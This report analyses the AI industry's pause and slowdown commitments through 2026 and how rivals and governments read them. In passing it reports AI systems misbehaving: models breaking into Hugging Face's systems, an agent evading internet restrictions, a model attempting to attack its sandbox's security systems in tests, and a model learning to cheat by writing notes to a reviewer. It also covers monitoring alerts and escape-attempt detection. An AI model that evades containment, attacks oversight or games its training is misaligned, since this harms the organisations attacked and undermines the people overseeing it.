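| OpenAI's training pause (summer 2026) | Two weeks | No | Not disclosed | It was over before OpenAI reported it |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training environments (summer 2026) | Several weeks | No | Not disclosed | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
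| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra (7 August 2026) | Until its safeguards were strong enough | Yes, in a written policy | A delay of unknown length | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run (disclosed 18 August 2026) | Until it had more evidence of safety | No | Not disclosed | OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August |
| Meta's delay of its Muse agent (2026) | Several months | No | Not disclosed | Meta's chief executive reported the delay afterwards |
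| OpenAI's halt after an agent evaded internet restrictions (September 2026) | No date | No | Not disclosed | OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on access to cryptography findings (December 2026) | No date | No | Not disclosed | Too recent to judge |

### From an open letter to a written promise

The best-known early call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit outside the industry. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* reported that few people expected a pause, either voluntary or imposed by government. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that only governments could stop every team. OpenAI did not stop, and it first paused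 any development over safety in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

Six months after the letter, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do and listed the security and release measures each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models advanced faster than it could put those measures in place.

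Under this condition-based limit, Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail them well before it became dangerous. If a model failed and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, the company would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, because it could not keep its promise if it ran out of money partway through.

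The policy let Anthropic relax its limits in two cases. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards global catastrophe, it might loosen its rules after consulting governments and making its case in public. It could also decide that a test had been too cautious, write a new one and carry on. But Anthropic said in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own acceptable, which ruled out the excuse that competitors were most likely to provide. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement to a British government initiative, described the policy as unilateral and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable part.

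### How the promise changed

In the first major revision of its policy, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a broader requirement to argue that a model was safe, and extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It also reviewed its first year under the policy. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques, and one set had not been designed to give the promised margin of safety. These lapses were probably as minor as Anthropic thought, but it responded by allowing more time between tests and no longer requiring the margin.

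In 2025 Anthropic twice relaxed its rules shortly before they would have applied. It had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. It abandoned that promise on 31 March and switched on its level 3 safeguards in May. On 14 May it also shortened the list of attackers that level 3 security had to withstand. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, which may well have been sound, but a rival could reasonably conclude that it would relax its written rules under pressure.

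The May 2025 version still required a pause if a model in training became as capable as one that needed level 3 security before that security was in place. But Anthropic reversed its 2023 footnote about competitors, writing that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

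Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause in February 2026, in an update that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the policy's most significant. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards that more capable models would need, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest protection against model theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by making the higher safeguard levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

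The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 2026 still contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive price or whose help has doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

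The first promise lets Anthropic use its lead for safety but not fall behind. Suppose it leads by six months and regards a lead of less than three months as insignificant. If Anthropic stopped, then by the simple formula used earlier, the promise would no longer bind it after three months if its follower continued at full pace, or after six months if the follower continued at half pace.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where a pause would be hardest to keep. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its policy therefore probably did not require any of the pauses it reported in 2026.

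OpenAI's equivalent document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" abilities in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than that competitor.

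| Policy | When it requires a pause or delay | What a rival's carelessness changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | When a model in training needs security that is not yet in place | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
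| Anthropic, July 2026 | For highly capable models, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful | If the rival is close behind, Anthropic has promised no delay |

### What an escape clause does to a promise

An escape clause can make a promise to pause easier to believe. Few rivals would expect a company to stay paused while a reckless competitor overtook it, so an unconditional promise is hard to believe. A developer that names its exceptions in advance can also use one without breaking its promise.

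The exceptions may cover most of what is likely to happen. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of using comparable safeguards. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so a clause that releases the developer when any rival is careless would release it 59% of the time. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them are careful would apply at most 41% of the time, and less often in practice because Anthropic must have strong evidence about each of them.

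A clause like OpenAI's gives rivals a small incentive to be careful. If a rival neglects its own safeguards, OpenAI may relax its expensive ones, and the rival would lose whatever advantage it gained from their slowing OpenAI down. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the careless company, which limits how far OpenAI's standards can fall, though they could still fall very far if that company has almost no safeguards.

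Withdrawing a promise damages the next one. Suppose a rival is 70% sure that a developer is steadfast rather than opportunistic. Over a few years, a steadfast developer would withdraw a costly promise 20% of the time and an opportunistic one 80% of the time. When the developer withdraws its promise, the rival should lower its estimate from 70% to 37%:

P(steadfast | withdrawal) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

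The rival should then give the developer's next comparable promise a 42% chance of surviving, compared with 62% before.

Trust falls much less if the promise had become nearly impossible to keep. If even a steadfast developer would withdraw it 60% of the time, the rival's estimate that the developer is steadfast falls only to 64%. Anthropic's defence is in effect that its promise had become this hard to keep, and the defence is somewhat persuasive. The company acted openly, gave its reasons and changed the policy before the situation it feared had arisen. The 2023 document also said the policy would probably change.

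One critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that in 2023. The texts support this criticism, since Anthropic had called the policy unilateral. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would instead make arguments that it found reasonable.

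Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding and grades its own progress towards them. A developer that promises only what it expects to achieve will break fewer promises, but its rivals also learn less from each promise.

### OpenAI's pause, slowdown and hold

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. It stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Fairly quickly, it allowed them to run again with restrictions, and then it reviewed each type of work separately. Even a developer that cared nothing for safety would probably have done much of this after such a break-in, so OpenAI's two-week training pause is weak evidence of commitment.

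The second reason, Astra's possibly Critical hacking abilities, triggered a written promise. OpenAI had once expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 version, saying that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical models and that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

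Whether OpenAI kept this promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework required a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did pause a significant number of Astra workloads, but it continued training and tests that met its new security requirements. It could argue that those requirements were the safeguards it had to specify, and that at first it only suspected that Astra was Critical. No one outside the company had agreed on what safeguards would be adequate. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group or decide without it.

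Around the time OpenAI disclosed the hold on its largest run, Mia Glaese, who leads its safety work, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal," Forkast reported. But OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after disclosing the hold. It announced the restart on 1 September in one paragraph of a long post about Astra's safeguards, *Path to Astra* (2026), and added that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Two days later it released Astra to the public.

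Competitors therefore learned of the restart four days late, and only because OpenAI told them. The hold had made headlines, but its end was easy to miss. A company that had slowed down in response, or sped up to exploit the delay, could have kept doing so for no reason.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI met its own condition, which was more evidence that its models behave as intended. In September it said it had restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. It did publish some encouraging evidence. In one test, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But the run OpenAI had held back was for future versions of Astra, and Astra's good behaviour does not guarantee the same from a more capable successor.

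The hold may have slowed OpenAI less than the word "hold" suggests. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Many of these experiments may have been small, and one very large run can matter more than hundreds of small ones. Still, a rival would have been wrong to assume that OpenAI had stopped running experiments.

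Astra's own delay is equally hard to measure, because OpenAI had not announced a release date before 7 August. It released the model less than four weeks later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra came from the company's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Every week of delay on such a model must have been expensive, but no one outside OpenAI knows how many weeks it lost.

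The cost of monitoring is easier to see. OpenAI put it at roughly 20% of the computing monitored. Because monitoring continues after training resumes, this installment cost may eventually exceed the cost of the pause. A developer that wanted only to look careful would be tempted to cut back on monitoring once attention had moved elsewhere, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has done so.

As part of the monitoring, OpenAI promised that staff would pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In the late-September incident, staff stopped the training about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If that alert was top-priority, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours, barely a month after setting it. It then halted far more than the rule required.

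### What Anthropic and Meta reported afterwards

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practises) for several weeks. The pause followed security incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July and the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. It was therefore very probably in force on 14 August, when Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards.

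The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can suspend some of a model's training without pausing the model. But a competitor that relied on the earlier statement would have thought Anthropic was working at full speed. By the end of August most of the training had resumed. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed better software to detect escape attempts.

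Anthropic also revealed several earlier interruptions. In February it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. It had noticed the model adding notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month after discovering that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it was really doing. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs.

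These interruptions came before the July break-ins, so Anthropic was not simply reacting to a scandal. But any developer gains from fixing the problems behind them, since a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is also a worse product. The April freeze applied only to changes, and Anthropic did not say that training stopped. The interruptions could not have influenced rivals at the time, because rivals did not know about them.

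Anthropic probably gave up more for the security effort to which it reassigned about 150 engineers in April. Its product teams also stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. This internal limit depended on conditions and involved a visible sacrifice. The effort also protected Anthropic's own property from thieves, who had a strong motive to steal a model like Mythos, so a purely commercial company might have done the same.

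In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism applies to both companies. Neither had promised its summer training pause in advance, and Anthropic paused six months after withdrawing its promise to pause. In this small sample, developers' written commitments were a poor guide to when they would pause.

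The only evidence on Meta is a remark by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said the company had delayed its Muse agent by several months to make it safe and secure (Associated Press, 2026). He was arguing that companies could manage safety without a coordinated slowdown, so he had a motive to present the delay as restraint. New software also often ships late for ordinary reasons. Meta had made no promise, and Associated Press did not report an original release date or what had changed in the meantime, so a competitor should infer very little from the delay.

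### Limits on who may use a model

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview lasted about two months, during which the company's partners could use the model to secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

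Some critics dismissed the April warnings as hype. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was better at finding them. The danger was therefore at least partly real, and Anthropic gave up some sales by withholding the model. But Anthropic also gained publicity and grateful partners, and could still use the model itself. OpenAI later adopted a similar limit, giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Because two competitors with different reputations adopted the same practice, it is weak evidence of how committed either is.

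Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons is much better evidence. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label can cost a company more than its government contracts, because other government contractors may stop using its products.

The courts have not agreed about the label.

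- Particle News' *Anthropic confirms leaked Claude Mythos begins early trials* reports that a federal judge in San Francisco first suspended it with a preliminary injunction.
- In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.
- On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one.

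On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic stated these limits before the government demanded that it drop them, and it kept them after being penalized. A company that did not care about the limits could have ended the dispute by dropping them. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer showing resolve, specifically resolve to restrict how others use its models.

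The inference is slightly weaker because Anthropic could afford the direct loss and the refusal may have pleased employees and other customers. The defence contracts mentioned earlier were capped at $200 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's reported revenue for the second quarter of 2026. A rival can also learn little from the refusal about whether Anthropic would stop training, which would damage its competitive position far more. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On that reasoning, a developer that shows it will enforce its limits may become a less attractive supplier to any customer that wants no limits.

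The most recent limit is on access to research findings rather than to a model. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Their AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secret. The companies said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, although The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them for one.

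Almost any developer would have kept such findings private. Publishing them could have helped criminals and angered the government, while secrecy did the companies little harm and let them continue the research. Their decision not to announce a pause is more informative than their secrecy, because it suggests that both companies valued the research enough to resist a request from a powerful agency. The statement gave no date or condition for lifting the restrictions, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the companies have kept to them.

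## How did rivals read the 2026 pauses and calls to slow down?

On 28 July 2026, before OpenAI or Anthropic had disclosed any training pause, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged Washington to back international work on technical methods and rules for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but some reports described the letter as a request for a slowdown.

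Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories to the letter, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Their employees therefore probably risked little by signing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that the industry might soon have to slow down, but that no company could risk doing so alone. Within three weeks OpenAI disclosed that it had unilaterally paused some of its training, and Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. Both were reacting to security incidents, so competitors still could not tell whether either would pause just because a rival had.

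Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He thought a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk.

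Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

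Anthropic committed only to the first step. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* reports that the evaluators would get a desk, a pass and a company laptop, and could publish their findings without letting Anthropic alter the text. Under the second step's checkpoints, a model that could escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before its developer went further. Only the steps that depended on others limited the pace of development. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic would let inspectors in, but not that it would slow down alone.

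### Support within hours

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

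These replies committed Anthropic's rivals to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis said the details needed work, and he already had a rival proposal for an industry body that would test models before release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk had suggested in July that competitors review one another's models. Altman's reply was the most informative because it matched Anthropic's only unilateral commitment. Within two and a half hours, he promised that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, would also admit evaluators with employee-like access.

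The next day Altman went further than Amodei in one respect, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work on shared safety standards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms that would make the idea "more than just talk", but insisted that a handful of companies should not control the technology.

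Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also thought developers could act without waiting for anyone, but he cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent to argue that no joint slowdown was needed, Associated Press reported. On that view, Meta would take a competitor's pause as a sign that the competitor had something to fix, and would have no reason to match it unless it found the same fault in its own systems.

### A cartel, a sales pitch or a gift to China

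Smaller companies had the most reason to suspect that the leaders wanted to preserve their lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face objected to leaving safety to a few laboratories working in private, but also asked for his company to join Anthropic's evaluator programme, which suggests that he saw some value in it.

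A checkpoint tied to capability would stop the most advanced developer first. By the time a smaller company reached it, the leader might already have shown how to pass. But the cost of inspection could favour large companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate, and few smaller developers could pay close to that much. The cartel theory is therefore a plausible account of what the rules might do, even if the leaders wanted them for safety.

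Other critics thought the intended audience was investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. His main objection applies even if Amodei was sincere, because Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. A week before the essay, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that laboratories stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products.

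A company preparing to sell shares does not obviously gain by promising slower progress, though it might if investors concluded that its models were extraordinarily powerful or that regulation would keep newcomers out. The two leading companies then made different choices. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record. Altman announced on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision makes it less likely that OpenAI supported pacing in order to sell shares. But OpenAI's operating losses had been widening, and a company in that position might have postponed its offering anyway.

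US officials were more worried about China than about monopoly. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins." KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable, but also to stay ahead of China.

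David Sacks, a former Trump official, also warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, yet he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their call was either a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain) or an election stunt. This is a fair test of a company that says it wants to slow down whatever others do, but Amodei had not said that. A developer that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown but feared being overtaken would also refuse to slow down alone.

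Amodei shared the fear of China, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. That limit is hard to reconcile with the extra year or two he hoped for. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only 6 to 7 months behind. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not closely follow American work. Even then, the United States could slow down by one year, but not by two without China's agreement or a wider lead.

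ChinaTalk is nonetheless more optimistic than Trump about slowing down alone, because Chinese laboratories depend partly on copying American work. It expects that limiting American companies' computing power or use of automated research would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. It finds that delaying releases might even increase the lead, as in the earlier example of a leader that withholds a finished model. A rival that relies on copying therefore cannot assume that every American slowdown will help it.

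### How China responded

The essay also called for measures against China. Amodei wanted Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, and to act against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. These measures fit his plan because a wider lead over China would leave more time to slow down, but they also meant that China would fall further behind before any negotiation began.

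#### Ministries

In a single question on 14 September, Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the call for a slowdown and Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger US security. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. He did not mention slowing down, and the transcript, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), does not make clear which part of the question he was answering.

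The next day, Bloomberg asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to clarify, and Guo gave a milder answer, neither accepting nor rejecting a joint slowdown. He said that the speed of AI's development made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

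The commerce ministry was harsher, but it was partly responding to US security agencies, which had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States was seeking to monopolize the industry.

On 14 September, two days after the essay, Chinese regulators also published a new version of their AI safety framework. They warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, and asked whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* says that an official standards body wrote the framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The standards body can hardly have drafted it in two days as a reply to Amodei, so the framework is better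 evidence of official concern than anything a spokesperson said that week.

#### State media

The state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial *Targeting China's AI* quoted the call for slower progress but aimed its criticism at the restrictions on chips and distillation and the measures to prevent model theft. It argued that Amodei wanted to widen the gap first and negotiate with Beijing afterwards, which is a hostile but not unfair summary. It also accepted that runaway technology was a danger to everyone.

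An editorial in China Daily, another state-owned paper, called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play". It said they aimed to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Yet the editorial also urged the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed their planned safety talks. Nine days later, China Daily's opinion piece *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) was gentler. It described the calls as a rare display of unity and asked how to govern AI effectively. It appeared the day before President Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump, which may explain the change of tone.

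Foreign readers sometimes treated statements in state media as statements by China's leaders. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself, though it came from a state newspaper. A competitor that made the same mistake would think China's position was firmer than it was.

#### Quoted experts

Global Times also interviewed Chinese analysts for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, thought American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. He said companies struggling to keep a lead "want everyone else to slow down", but predicted that no company would actually slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, saw the calls to slow down as a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them a decisive lead. In the terms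 used earlier, Ma inferred that the companies had little confidence about winning, and Li inferred that their capability was disappointing.

Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, instead criticized Washington. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, he worried that American politicians' determination to contain China was pushing safety aside. The newspaper Global Times chose whom to quote, so these interviews show which views it wanted to publish and perhaps little about how common those views are in China.

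#### What the chip demands hide

China's hostility to the essay is weak evidence of how it would answer a proposal to slow down on equal terms. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept such a proposal. Because the essay also included chip restrictions, there might be a 90% chance that a willing government would condemn it and a 95% chance that an unwilling one would. The condemnation should then lower the observer's estimate only to 29%. If Amodei had proposed only a joint slowdown, those chances might have been 20% and 80%, and condemnation would have lowered the estimate to about 10%.

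The US and Chinese governments each objected most to the part of the plan that would restrain their own country. Trump rejected the slowdown, but he was less strict than Amodei about chips and had been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

### What companies and governments did next

The companies that had agreed to pace the frontier kept releasing models. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* records the release of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and *AI #191* discusses Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Meta's Muse Wonder and a new Anthropic agent, Claude Duet. *AI #196* notes that by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google had released Gemini Neon. These releases are only weak evidence that nobody slowed down, because much of the training probably took place before Amodei's essay and a slower pace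 of training would show up in later models.

| | Response in September | Conduct by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing and promised to admit evaluators | Admitted evaluators with limited access, released new products and sold shares |
| OpenAI | Agreed and made the same promise | Postponed its share sale, halted some training after an incident and released new models |
| Google | Hassabis supported the direction | Released new models and agreed to outside auditors |
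| Meta | Zuckerberg preferred separate action | Released a new model and agreed to outside auditors |
| SpaceX | Musk said Amodei was right | Agreed to outside auditors |
| US government | Trump rejected a slowdown | Signed a safety accord with companies and worked on a hotline with China |
| Chinese government | Criticised "fear-mongering", then stressed safeguards | Published its safety framework and held talks with the United States |

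Rivals were much readier to match Anthropic on outside inspection than on slowing down. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had begun work. But Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories had not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because they had intellectual property to protect. Partial access may still reveal a great deal, but it would be less useful for checking a pause if evaluators could not see every training run, since a company could move the work to runs they could not see.

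The fee paid to Accenture is an installment cost of the kind described earlier. A developer that wanted only a day of good publicity would have little reason to commit to five years of payments, although it might be able to cancel the contract. The fee also creates a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for $200 million a year may hesitate to embarrass it. The American Conservative also questions the independence of METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei named. A co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

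The US government went further than Trump's first reaction suggested. On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the slowdown effort a conspiracy, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

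None of these deadlines requires a company to train more slowly, but they extend something like Amodei's first step to Meta, whose chief executive had opposed coordination, and to SpaceX, whose chief executive had endorsed Amodei in three words without promising anything. The end of December will be an early test because outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they will find it harder to judge how much the auditor may examine.

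Washington and Beijing also kept talking. Reuters reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) that officials had planned AI safety discussions for mid-September, before the meeting between Trump and Xi. Amodei later applauded White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would not itself slow development, but it could help each side learn about a danger that might persuade it to stop.

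### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally prevents competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so an agreement among the leading developers to hold back their models could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the government to organise the coordination and grant a narrow exemption. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also thought companies should work together on voluntary standards while Congress considered new laws.

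On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Courts usually look for evidence of an agreement between competitors, because companies may lawfully act alike for separate reasons. The quick public endorsements at least gave the plaintiffs a sequence of events to cite.

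This makes some ways of matching a pause legally riskier than others. A developer that stops for its own reasons and invites nobody to join is fairly safe, while one that promises to stop if its competitors do comes much closer to offering them a deal. Yet in a prisoner's dilemma, only the conditional promise can persuade a selfish rival to pause. Competitors would also have to share information about their training to enforce such a deal, which could create further legal trouble. Embedded evaluators might reduce this problem by verifying each company's pause without revealing its plans to competitors.

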